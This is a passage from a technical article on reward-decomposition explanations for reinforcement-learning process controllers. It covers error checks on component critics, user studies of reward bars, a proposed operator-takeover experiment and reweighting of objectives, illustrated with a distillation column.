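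The reward difference explanation (RDX) subtracts one move's component values from the other's, which cancels any error the two moves share. If the quality head is 5 points too high for both A and B, the quality difference between them is still correct. Errors that differ between the moves remain, and they are likely to be largest when one move is common in the data and the other is rare.

### How a small error changes the reasons

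Move A is predicted to beat move B by 12 points on quality and 2 on throughput, and to lose by 6 on energy and 3 on the flooding constraint. The table shows the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) for these predictions, and what the MSX should be if they are slightly wrong.

| True advantages of A over B | Sum | Sufficient advantages | Critical disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 12, throughput 2 (as predicted) | +5 | Quality | Energy |
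| Quality 8, throughput 2 | +1 | Quality and throughput | Energy and constraint |
| Quality 8, throughput 6 | +5 | Quality and throughput | Energy and constraint |

If the true quality advantage is 8, raising the steam is still better by 1 point. But quality alone no longer outweighs the disadvantages of 9, so the explanation must also include throughput as a reason and the smaller margin to flooding as a loss. The original explanation left out flooding. The error of 4 points is small next to the throughput value of 95. In the last row, the errors on quality and throughput cancel, so the total is exactly right and testing it cannot reveal them.

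An engineer can estimate how often errors in the component values would make an explanation wrong. Suppose the quality values of A and B each have a standard error of 3 points, and the errors are independent. The difference between the two values then has a standard error of about 4.2 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the true advantage is 9 or less about one time in four, and the short list is wrong at least that often even if every other component is exact.

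### Sums and signs

Engineers can check component values in several ways, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Components add up to the total | A missing term, a wrong sign or weight | Errors that cancel |
| Values stay within possible limits | Training faults that produce impossible values | Wrong values that are possible |
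| Predictions match later measurements | Wrong policy, missing inputs, biased heads | Errors about moves the plant didn't make |
| Simulated runs agree, including after forced moves | Errors about rejected moves | Faults in the simulator, very rare events |
| Several critics agree | Operating points with little data | Errors that all the critics share |

Checking that the component values sum to the total is informative only if the total is estimated separately. SAC-D calculates its total by adding up the heads, so it always passes this check. Engineers who add component critics to an existing controller and still have its original critic can compare the summed component values with the original critic's value. If the component values for move A sum to 44 points and the original critic's value is 39, at least one of them is wrong.

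The sign of a pure penalty's component value is a stronger test. Every reward is zero or negative, so the value can't be positive. The differences in an RDX can still be positive. Move C has a 9-point advantage over A on energy, although both energy values are negative. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) uses a more general limit. If a component's reward never exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, its discounted sum can't exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. If the column can't lose more than 0.6 points to energy in one step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its energy value must lie between −60 and 0.

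Juozapaitis and colleagues found a training fault this way. Their moon-landing controller trained with HRA had huge positive values for components they regarded as pure penalties. They traced the problem to Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the step size for each weight in the network. Early in training, Adam could push an estimate slightly above zero. The next target included that estimate, so the error grew. HRA's learning rule probably made this worse, because each head uses its own highest next value, which is more likely to be one that is wrongly positive.

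The total could not have exposed this fault, because a lander's total value can correctly be positive or negative, and only a component can have an impossible sign. But the high-speed penalty, the example Juozapaitis and colleagues give, is a poor candidate for this test. The simulator awards points for slowing down, so a lander moving at a speed of 0.5 could correctly have a speed value of up to about 50. Engineers should read the reward code before deciding which components can never be positive.

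MacGlashan and colleagues applied the test to the crash penalty and the two fuel costs, which are true penalties. Once their controller had learned to land, its crash value oscillated around zero. Crashes were rare by then, so the correct value was only slightly negative and a small error could make it positive. They corrected this by capping the training target at zero:

$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\left(0,\;r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\right)$$

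They also added a penalty to the training error whenever the estimate itself was positive. The crash values then stayed negative, and the controller landed as well as before. The oscillation was strongest when the program kept only its latest 20,000 steps of experience, rather than the million used in the main experiments, so the problem may be milder in ordinary training.

Capping an estimate removes impossible values but not the error that produced them. Suppose the true crash value is −1 and the estimate is −4 half the time and +2 the other half. A cap at zero changes the +2 to 0, so the average falls from −1 to −2 and the danger looks twice as large as it is. The cap also hides the impossible values that would have revealed the error, so an engineer who uses one should log how often it takes effect.

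### Comparing predictions with what happened

If a plant logs each reward component, engineers can add up each component's discounted rewards after a move and compare the total with the prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues did this for the moon landing and found that most components matched well. Near the end of a flight, however, every prediction became flat. This was correct for most components, because a lander at rest burns no fuel and doesn't change speed, but the prediction for the landing component should have kept rising.

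The simulator gives the landing reward many frames after touchdown, and the controller's inputs stay constant until then. Discounting makes the true value rise from about 78 to 100 points over the last 25 frames, but a network with constant inputs gives a constant output. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore added an input that counts the frames since the lander came to rest. They trained one predictor with this input and one without it on 2,000 flights, and tested both on 200 further landings. Over the last 25 frames, the extra input reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 points and raised the correlation with the measured values from 0.52 to 0.996.

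Comparing totals could also have shown a gap of about 5 points, but any of nine components might have caused it. Comparing the components separately traced the gap to the landing reward, and from there to the wait after touchdown. A column could have the same fault if the quality reward arrives with a laboratory report every four hours and the time since the last sample is not an input. The quality prediction would then stay flat between reports, while the energy and throughput predictions would match their meters.

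A comparison can show that a head is wrong without showing which measurement caused the error. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that component Q-values don't reveal which parts of the state each estimate relies on. They train a new controller with a learned filter on each component's inputs. With an existing critic, an engineer can change one measurement at a time and watch how one head's estimate responds. A quality head is suspect if its estimate hardly changes with the purity analyser's reading.

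Comparing predictions with measured returns takes time on a slow process. Each prediction for the column needs about 25 hours of data, so a month gives only 29 separate periods. If the returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average error over a month has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A month is therefore enough to detect a steady bias of 5 points, but not to test an operating point that the column visits only twice in that time. The engineer should still sort the comparisons by feed rate and composition, because a head that is accurate on average may be much too optimistic at high feed.

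### Forcing the other move in a simulator

Plant measurements can't test move B while the controller keeps choosing move A, but a simulator can. Li and colleagues used one to check a critic on a simulated puzzle. They took 128 recorded situations and changed the first move in six stages, from the recorded move to a random one. After forcing that move, they let the policy continue and compared the average result of 64 runs with the critic's prediction.

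For the column, an engineer would run A and B from the same state with the same sequence of feed disturbances, and record each component separately. Much of the random variation then cancels in the difference between A and B.

The pattern of errors helps identify their cause. If retraining the component critics on fresh runs of the current policy removes the errors, the old values probably belonged to an earlier policy. Errors that persist for the policy's own moves suggest a missing input. If the predictions fail only after forced moves, the critic has seen too few of those moves.

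Sixty-four runs are too few for an event as rare as a flood, and some critics that predict a range of outcomes have a similar limitation. Haußmann and Kandemir prove that a critic that represents the future as *M* equally likely outcomes can't represent an event with a probability below 1/*M*. With 128 outcomes, if the true probability of a flood is 0.3 percent, the critic can only predict zero or at least about 0.8 percent.

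The result of a fidelity test also depends on which moves it includes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that existing criteria rank explanations differently, and breaks such tests down into the comparisons they make, how they judge each one, and how they combine the results. If one critic errs by 1 point on chosen moves and 8 on rejected ones, while another errs by 3 on both, the first looks better on the plant's own records, which cover only chosen moves. But an RDX compares a chosen move with a rejected one, so the first critic's errors can add up to 9 points, compared with 6 for the second.

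### When several critics disagree

Engineers without a good simulator can train several critics from different initial weights and treat disagreement between them as a warning. SAC-D already trains two, so a first comparison takes almost no extra work. The engineer has to compare each component separately, because the totals can match even when the components differ. For example, if one critic gives −8 for quality and 95 for throughput, and the other gives −12 and 99, both total 87.

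In the puzzle test, disagreement between two critics and the prediction error both rose as the moves became less familiar. The rank correlation was 0.943, but Li and colleagues calculated it from six averages on a single task. With so few values, a correlation of 0.943 means that only one neighbouring pair was out of order. It doesn't show whether disagreement can identify an individual wrong prediction.

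One test suggests that disagreement among critics often doesn't show how wrong their predictions are. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) examined groups of five critics that predicted costs for 15 trained policies on simulated robot tasks. Over 223,607 steps, disagreement had almost no relation to the size of the error, with an average rank correlation of −0.03. It identified the largest tenth of the errors with a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

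Hou and colleagues then retrained the critics without the 20% of the data that had the most extreme readings. Disagreement among these critics identified the missing region with a score of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for critics trained on the same amount of data from all regions. Disagreement therefore indicates where data are missing, which only partly overlaps with where predictions are wrong. This helps explain why the two studies' results differ, because the puzzle test deliberately moved away from the data, while most of the 223,607 steps came from the policies' ordinary behaviour, where errors have other causes.

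Critics can agree and still be wrong if they share an error. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the five critics learned from the same targets, so a fault in the targets would affect them all equally. SAC-D's two critics also share their targets. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about pairs of critics, and adds a fixed minimum to its uncertainty estimate so that it never falls to zero when the critics agree.

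*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns groups of automated judges, shows how much a shared error can hide. If *J* judges have random errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, their expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

where *D* is the average squared distance from the group's mean. The same calculation applies to critics. With five critics, a typical error of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9, *D* is 8, which corresponds to a spread of 2.8 points. A display that used this spread as its margin of error would understate the error by more than a factor of three. Only an outside reference, such as measured returns, can reveal the shared part.

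Disagreement among the critics can also raise false alarms. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) points out that disagreement alone doesn't separate ordinary randomness from a real change in conditions. An unsteady feed might therefore make the critics disagree even at a familiar operating point.

Retraining adds another source of variation. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ten training runs on each of 18 simulated tasks and found that the Q-values differed between runs. The size of these differences varied by task, and early disagreement between the two critics within a single run explained 77 percent of that variation. Some of the differences between runs may reflect real differences in value, because each run produces its own policy. To test an explanation, an engineer should keep the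 policy fixed and retrain only the critics, as Hou and colleagues did.

A direct test of familiarity can supplement these checks. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes a detector based on an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. Poor reconstruction suggests unfamiliar data, although the network sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar data well. On the column, the detector's input should include the move as well as the state, because a large feed cut can be unfamiliar even in an ordinary state.

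### Cautious critics and biased explanations

Many training methods lower the estimated value of moves with little data, so that the controller doesn't choose moves because their values are overestimated. On the puzzle, Li and colleagues found that the strongest fixed setting cut overestimation from 38 to 10.5 percent of the normal range of returns, but the success rate fell from 49 to 36.5 percent. A setting that lowered values further only when the critics' estimates differed cut overestimation to 16.5 percent and kept the success rate at about 51 percent.

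A critic that gives unfamiliar moves low scores can make a controller safer but its explanations less fair. If an operator proposes a move that the controller rarely tried, the display would show the penalty for unfamiliarity as a disadvantage in energy or quality, and the operator could not tell whether the move was bad or just unusual. The engineer can avoid this by training separate component critics for the display, without that penalty, and by marking moves that have little data.

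### What the bars are worth at takeover

An operator about to take over can check a component bar against plant readings, which is impossible with a total score. If the display credits more steam with 12 points of quality while the analyser shows purity steady and well above specification, the operator has good reason to doubt the bar. An operator who sees the pressure drop rising can likewise question a flooding penalty that has hardly changed. These checks use knowledge that the critic may not have.

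The bars can mislead because they look equally precise at every operating point. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that value estimates represent "an agent's beliefs, not ground truth". The flooding bar is the most dangerous. If the training data contain no floods near the current operating point, the critic has never received a flooding penalty there and may predict almost none, even if the column is unsafe. The bar would then be small because data are missing, but it would still reassure the operator.

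The bars are therefore more useful as estimates to check against the instruments than as a reason to leave the controller in charge. The display should show how many similar moves the training data contain and how much the critics' estimates differ for each component. Where there are almost no similar moves, it should leave the bar blank and show the measured distance to the flooding limit.

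## Do people understand a controller better when they see the split?

Even accurate component values help an operator only if the operator draws the right conclusions from them. Researchers have tested how well students and online volunteers do this after watching programs play games or drive simulated cars.

### A tank with four targets

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 students at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Each student watched a program play a simple strategy game. The program controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each of 14 decisions it had to attack something in one quadrant. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when the tank or its allies took damage.

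At each decision, the students predicted the target and then saw the actual move. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation. One group saw reward bars, which split the Q-value of each of the four moves into six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. Another saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect a value. A third group saw both. At the end, every student described how the program chose its moves. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four facts: the program acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than allies, and prefers large, healthy targets.

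Only the students who saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanation. The p-value was 0.005, which means a difference at least this large would arise about once in 200 such studies if the explanations had no effect. When Anderson and colleagues pooled everyone who had seen bars, with or without maps, that group scored higher than everyone else (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

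The pooled result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that bars work alone, because about half of the students who saw bars also had the maps. The tutorial may also have helped, because it told students that the bars were the program's prediction of its future score. That nearly gives away one of the four facts, that the program maximizes its score. Of the 46 students who wrote this fact, 36 had seen bars.

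The bars also took effort to read. With four moves and six reward types, the screen showed 24 bars. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the fuller account of the study, reports that students who saw bars rated mental demand higher on a standard workload questionnaire than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007). Students had up to eight minutes for most decisions, but the group that saw both bars and maps ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

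### Better descriptions without better predictions

The explanations did not reliably help the students predict the controller's moves, as a better understanding should. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, the students without explanations did best and those with both explanations did worst. At one of these, a student without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the least health. A student with both tried to combine the tank's own health, the targets' allegiance and their health, and chose the wrong target.

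The bars seemed most useful when an enemy tank was on the map. Many students expected the program to attack the tank, often to protect an ally, but it ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy. Students who had seen bars predicted its choices more accurately at all three decisions involving a tank, but the evidence is weak. At the hardest of the three, 13 of the 19 students who predicted correctly had seen bars. Since half of all students had seen them, chance alone would produce a majority at least that large about 8 percent of the time.

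None of the six reward types was for destroying tanks, so the bars may have helped partly by showing that this wasn't rewarded. A plant operator could make the same mistake as the students and assume that the optimizer protects something its reward doesn't include, such as the cooling water supply. A complete list of components would correct that assumption.

The scoring of the predictions was crude because it gave no more credit for picking the program's second choice than for picking its last. At the first decision, the program's Q-values for the four quadrants were 31, −28, −284 and −313. A student who picked the second-best quadrant was off by 59 points, and one who picked the third-best was off by 315, but both scored zero. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with partial credit in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. They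 still found no significant difference between the groups, whether they measured the error in points (p = 0.87) or in ranks (p = 0.59). Crude scoring therefore doesn't explain the lack of a measured benefit, although groups of about 30 students are too small to rule out a modest one.

The bars also changed what students paid attention to. Many who had seen them tried to predict the next move by imagining its bars. Students who saw bars without maps referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group (p = 0.0007). This would be a serious drawback in a control room, because operators can catch a wrong bar only by comparing it with the instruments. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the screen layout contributed, since the bars were some distance from the game map and time was limited. A plant display could put each bar beside the measurement that can confirm it, with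 the quality bar next to the purity trend and the flooding bar next to the pressure drop.

### The fault that eight students noticed

The trained program attacked an ally only when it had no other target, but its component values predicted heavy damage to allies even for many moves that attacked enemies. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and traced it to the training rule, decomposed SARSA, whose values account for the random moves the program makes while exploring. Even at the end of training, one move in ten was random, and some of these hit allies.

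All eight students who described this fault had seen the bars. One wrote that the program seemed afraid of being placed on a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to do a lot of damage to its own side. The highest-scoring student explained that the program had come to value its own destruction, because staying alive might force it to attack allies.

If the bars made no difference, there would be about a 0.3 percent chance that all eight came from the half of the students who saw them. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers coded the descriptions for 18 features and singled out this one afterwards. The result is still plausible, because the fault was in the program's predictions and students without bars could not see it directly.

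The students could recognize the fault by comparing the bars, which predicted damage to allies, with the game, in which the program avoided it. An operator could do the same with a distillation column. If the flooding bar stays strongly negative for every move, although the column has run for months without coming near its limit, the critic's estimates may still reflect accidents from its training.

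However, few people made the comparison. Only 13 percent of the about 62 students who saw the bars reported the fault. The true share may be higher, because this count comes from the final descriptions, in which students were asked to explain how the program worked, not what was wrong with it. Even so, a plant can't rely on one operator on shift to notice such a fault. An engineer can find it more reliably by comparing predicted and actual penalties in recorded data.

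The bars also revealed some kinds of oddity better than others. The program became reckless when the tank was close to destruction, and 10 of the 15 students who noticed this had seen saliency maps.

### Reading a driver's priorities

Later studies tested the narrower question of whether people can tell which objectives a controller puts first. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained several programs with different priorities for a simulated highway and for the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. One driving program, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Online volunteers judged which of two objectives had higher priority for a program. After screening, 127 people remained in the driving study and 159 in the *Ms. Pac-Man*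 study.

Half of the groups saw reward bars. Some groups saw a *policy summary*, a selection of moments in which the choice of move mattered most, and the others saw moments picked at random. Bars improved people's judgements in both settings. With random moments, the p-value was 0.014 for driving and below 0.001 for *Ms. Pac-Man*. Adding a policy summary to the bars gave no significant further gain overall, though it may have helped when two priorities were close. For the driver with 8 points for speed and 5 for lane changes, 55 percent of people with bars and a summary compared these two correctly, against 44 percent with bars and random moments, but the margins of error overlap widely.

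This is good evidence that people can read the bars, but the test favoured the bars. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task, because a person could often answer by finding the longest bar. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the programs' Q-values, the kind of numbers the bars showed. People in that study also saw bars only for the move the program made. On the column, the longest bar did not explain why the controller raised the steam instead of holding.

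Amitai and colleagues tested reward bars combined with videos of what would have happened otherwise. The videos showed the simulated car for a few steps after its chosen move and, from the same scene, after its second choice. Volunteers again judged the drivers' priorities. In one study, 115 people each used one type of explanation, and in another, 49 people used all three. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

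| What people saw | 115 people, one display each | 49 people, all three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes without explanation | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos together | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than bars or videos alone (p < 0.001), while bars and videos did not differ significantly. The 49 people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the larger study did not have this problem and its figure was almost the same. Even with the combination, people got more than a third of the answers wrong.

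The equivalent on a column would be to show curves of the forecast purity and pressure drop after each of two moves, next to bars for the differences in reward components. The operator could then see both the predicted outcomes and how the controller values them.

People did not necessarily like the display that helped them most. Of the 49 who tried all three, 28 ranked the videos first and 26 ranked the combination last. One called the combination too confusing. In the larger study, people who saw no explanation gave the highest satisfaction ratings and the fewest correct answers, though the satisfaction differences were not significant. A plant that chose its display by asking operators which they preferred could easily pick a less helpful one.

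The driving and *Ms. Pac-Man* programs all used HRA, in which each component can be updated as if the next move will be the best one for that component. Septon and colleagues state that they updated the components separately in this way, while Amitai and colleagues name the design but don't describe the update. The bars may therefore have been inaccurate as forecasts. Bars of the wrong length can still be in the right order, so this matters little when people only have to rank two priorities, but it would matter a great deal to an operator weighing 12 points of quality against 9 points of steam and flooding risk.

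### From volunteers to operators

No published study appears to have tested reward decomposition with plant operators or process engineers, although researchers are interested in the method. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine it with other kinds of explanation, including work by Anderson, Amitai and their colleagues.

Work aimed at professionals has not included such a test. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a program to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. They explained its choices with saliency maps and planned to add reward decomposition, but ran no tests with air traffic controllers. Kim and colleagues split a process controller's reward but did not include operators in their evaluation. Bezold and colleagues explained only the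 influence of the measurements in their work on industrial air compressors, although their reward was a sum that they could have split exactly.

The results with volunteers may not carry over to a control room, partly because operators know their plant far better than the students knew the game. That knowledge could help operators spot a bar that makes no sense, but they may also need the bars less. Among students who saw no bars, those with a background in engineering or strategy games described the program better, but this background made little difference among students who saw bars. This may mean that bars partly make up for missing experience, and so would help a trainee more than an operator with twenty years on the column.

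The choices were also simpler than a plant optimizer's. The tank had four possible targets and the car five possible moves, while an optimizer may adjust several setpoints at once, each over a continuous range. The games also paused, so students could study a map for minutes, whereas conditions in a column keep changing while the operator reads, often with alarms sounding.

Some of the difficulty may come from the displays rather than the method. People in these studies saw the component values of each move and had to subtract them themselves to compare moves. They did not see a reward difference explanation (RDX), which does the subtraction, or a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which shortens the list. For a comparison of two moves in the tank game, an RDX would have replaced 12 bars with six. This might have reduced the workload, but it hasn't been tested.

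The most important difference is that the volunteers had to describe a program, predict its behavior or rank its priorities, while an operator has to decide whether to leave the optimizer in control. An operator can know that a controller puts quality ahead of energy and still not know whether its current action is a mistake.

### A test with faulty optimizers

Testing that decision requires a realistic control room, and Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used a suitable one in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They had 47 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant through upsets such as a failure of the pressure control in a methanol tank and a cooling fault that set off a cascade of alarms. One group had ordinary on-screen procedures, and the other also had an AI system that identified the likely cause and recommended what to do, sometimes including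 the exact valve setting.

The AI support improved performance and reduced workload, but Abbas and colleagues warn that it may also reduce awareness of the plant's condition and lead people to rely on it too much. Their study could not show how dangerous that reliance is, because in their scenarios following the AI's settings exactly was the best way to restore the plant. The decisive experiment has to include optimizers that are wrong. On the distillation column, the cases might look like this:

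| Optimizer | Situation | What the bars show | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Purity is about to slip, so it raises the steam | A quality gain that outweighs the energy cost | Leave it in charge |
| Outdated weight | The price of steam has doubled, but the reward uses the old price | An energy cost that is too small | Take over |
| Misleading measurement | It infers purity from a temperature that no longer matches it | A large quality gain, while the analyser shows purity well above specification | Take over |
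| Missing experience | The training data contain no floods at this feed rate | A small flooding penalty, although the pressure drop is rising | Take over |

The last case matters most for safety, because the bars could do harm by reassuring the operator. For every case, the researchers would first run the simulator with and without a takeover, under the same disturbances, to confirm which response is right.

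The participants should be working operators who know this kind of column. Each would handle upsets using three displays, in varying order. One would show the normal screens and the optimizer's move. Another would add forecasts of purity, pressure drop and steam use for that move and for one alternative. The last would add the RDX to those forecasts. Comparing the last two displays would show what the split adds beyond a good forecast, which a plant can produce without component critics.

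The main measure should be takeover quality, meaning how often operators take over from a faulty optimizer in time and how often they interrupt a sound one. Researchers need both figures. Suppose that operators take over in 50 percent of faulty cases and 30 percent of sound ones with forecasts alone, and in 80 and 60 percent with the bars added. Operators would catch more faults with the bars, but only because they had become more suspicious of everything. The gap between the two figures would be 20 points either way, so operators would be hardly any better at telling a faulty optimizer from a sound one.

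Time off specification, floods and steam use would show how the decisions affected the plant's performance. A workload questionnaire and short questions about the state of the column would show whether the bars draw attention away from the instruments, as they may have done with the students.

Such a test is feasible, but it would need about 93 faulty cases per display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent in justified takeovers. Twenty-four operators who each faced four faulty cases with each display would supply 96 per display. This estimate is rough because it treats each operator's decisions as independent of one another. Sound cases should outnumber faulty ones, since operators who meet a fault every few minutes will soon distrust any optimizer.

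If adding the bars led to more justified takeovers without adding needless ones, operators would have a good reason to want the split. If forecasts alone did as well, a plant could leave the bars off the operators' screens. If the bars delayed takeovers when the flooding penalty was falsely small, the plant would have to weigh that danger against any benefit in other cases.

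## Can operators use the split to change the plant's priorities?

An operator who thinks the optimizer uses too much steam to increase throughput may prefer to raise the weight on energy rather than take over, because that seems simpler. Component values make it easy to preview how the new weight would affect the next move, but they don't show what a controller retrained with that weight would do.

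### Doubling the weight on energy

The weights are separate from the component Q-values and multiply them only when the components are added up. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, this lets the same critic evaluate the current policy for any combination of weights. To double the energy weight on the distillation column, an engineer doubles the energy Q-values and adds up the components again.

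| Move | Energy | All other components | Total now | Total with energy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: raise the steam | −42 | +81 | 39 | −3 |
| B: hold | −36 | +70 | 34 | −2 |
| C: cut the feed | −33 | +70 | 37 | +4 |

Cutting the feed now ranks first, and raising the steam ranks last. The table also shows when C overtakes A. Without energy, A leads C by 11 points, and it loses 9 of them on energy, so C moves ahead when the energy weight rises by more than 2/9, or about 22 percent. If steam has become 10 percent more expensive since the engineers set the weights, A is still the better move.

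A controller trained with drQ responds to a new weight immediately, because it picks the move with the highest weighted sum of component values. With an actor-critic method, a new weight changes the display, but the controller moves the steam valve as before until someone retrains the policy network.

### Why the new totals are only a first step

C's new total of +4 is still calculated as if the old policy makes every later move. That policy was optimized with little weight on steam use and may restore the feed five minutes later. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their method, that applying new weights to the split does not predict the results of optimizing the policy again.

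The old policy's later moves can even make the preview favour the wrong first move. Suppose a plant can either keep to one column or start a second and run both hard or gently. Without discounting, the results are as follows.

| Plan | Energy | Throughput | Total now | Total with energy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the second column, run both hard | −14 | +21 | 7 | −7 |
| Start the second column, run both gently | −5 | +11 | 6 | +1 |
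| Keep to one column | −4 | +7 | 3 | −1 |

The old policy runs both columns hard, so its component values for starting the second column are −14 for energy and +21 for the other component. Doubling the weight on energy brings their total to −7, so running only one column looks better, at −1. A retrained controller would start the second column and run both gently, for a total of +1.

Reweighting can still help without retraining. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) studied controllers whose reward weights change, as when a factory's product prices vary but its production line stays the same. Their successor features are component Q-values before weighting. They proved that choosing the action with the highest reweighted total at every step does at least as well under the new weights as the old policy, if the Q-values are exact.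 In the example, this method scores −1, while the old policy would score −7.

They also proved a limit on how far this shortcut can fall short of the best policy for the new weights. If the old policy was the best for the old weights, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\lVert w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}}\rVert+\varepsilon\right)$$

where φ_max is the largest length of the vector of component rewards in one step, and ε is the largest error in the reweighted Q-values. The limit grows with the change in weights, so small adjustments are safer than large ones. For large changes it is too loose to reassure anyone. If γ is 0.99, φ_max is 1 and the energy weight goes from 1 to 2, the possible loss is 200 points even with exact values, about five times move A's original total.

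A controller that follows the reweighted totals is also a new policy, so the engineer has to train the component critics again.

None of this matters if a decision has no later consequences. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at the image-sharing service Pinterest in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*. Their program chooses how to rank images for each request. One output predicts whether the user will save an image, and the other predicts whether the user will view related images. Managers can change the balance between the two with a single setting, without retraining, because the discount factor is zero, which means each value covers only the current request. A column's control moves affect its purity for hours, so operators can't safely change its priorities this way.

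### A tuning case from video streaming

Reweighting can still help engineers decide what to try in the next round of training. Patel and colleagues used their CrystalBox predictions this way for a video-streaming controller that sometimes lowered picture quality even though conditions seemed good. Each time this happened, they compared the controller's choice with keeping the previous quality and recorded which reward component differed most.

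When stalling had a weight of 100, its penalty was usually the dominant component, which suggested that the weight was too high. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often in such moments, and stalling was less often the main reason.

The explanations showed which weight to reduce, but engineers had to find a suitable value by trying several and training a separate controller for each. The comparison also does not show how much more stalling viewers experienced. On a column, an engineer who reduced the flooding penalty because it seemed to dominate would need to count floods as well as measure steam savings.

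Changing weights works better while the policy is still learning. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that their simulated walker often stood still early in training on difficult ground, because the penalty for falling outweighed the reward for moving forward. They started the weight on falling at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. The walker made more progress early on and learned faster. The policy could adapt to each new weight, and the final weight was the intended one.

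### Choosing among trained policies

Engineers can also train several policies in advance and let operators switch between them. This is common in *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which keeps the objectives separate instead of fixing one set of weights. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (2025) defines the *Pareto set* as all the policies that no other policy dominates, and the *Pareto front* as their scores. Switching between policies in the Pareto set can improve one objective only by making another worse.

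Suppose the column has three such policies, each with its own component critics. The first is the existing controller.

| Policy | Energy | Quality | Throughput | Constraint | Total now | Total with energy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full output | −42 | −8 | +95 | −6 | 39 | −3 |
| Balanced | −30 | −7 | +75 | −3 | 35 | +5 |
| Low energy | −20 | −6 | +55 | −2 | 27 | +7 |

Reweighting now gives a proper forecast because each row describes a policy that will stay in control. Full output is best until the energy weight has risen by a third. The balanced policy is best for increases between a third and 80 percent, and the low-energy policy is best beyond that.

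In *MORL4PC*, Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues (2025) built a Pareto set for a simulated chemical reactor whose controller sets the cooling water temperature. The two objectives were to keep the concentration near its setpoint and to limit the cost of heating or cooling plus a charge for emergency shutdowns. They used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with many policy networks, runs each in the simulator, keeps those with the best trade-offs, and creates new candidates by combining and randomly changing their parameters. After many rounds, the surviving networks form the Pareto set.

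They then simulated fouling, a build-up of material that gradually reduces heat transfer. Switching between policies kept the concentration much closer to its setpoint than using one policy throughout, while costs differed little. This supports switching, but the gain may not have come from changing priorities. The policies' only inputs were the concentration and temperature, so switching may have compensated for the lack of a direct measurement of fouling. A policy trained on fouled reactors might do as well. No operators took part, and Kotecha and colleagues do not give a rule for when to switch.

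An evolutionary search can find compromises that weights miss. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. None dominates another, but no weights make the middle one best. With equal weights, it scores 4 and the others score 5. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that linear weights find only the convex part of the front. This limit disappears if a policy may choose moves at random, because a mixture of the two extremes could average 5 on both objectives. But that average may not satisfy a customer who needs steady purity.

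A *preference-conditioned* policy takes the weights as an input, so one network can serve many trade-offs instead of a separate network for each. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) trains one such policy to balance a heavy vehicle's energy use and emissions. Whatever the weights, the battery must finish the drive within 0.2 percentage points of 55 percent charge. A plant could similarly let operators adjust the weights on energy and output but not the flooding limit.

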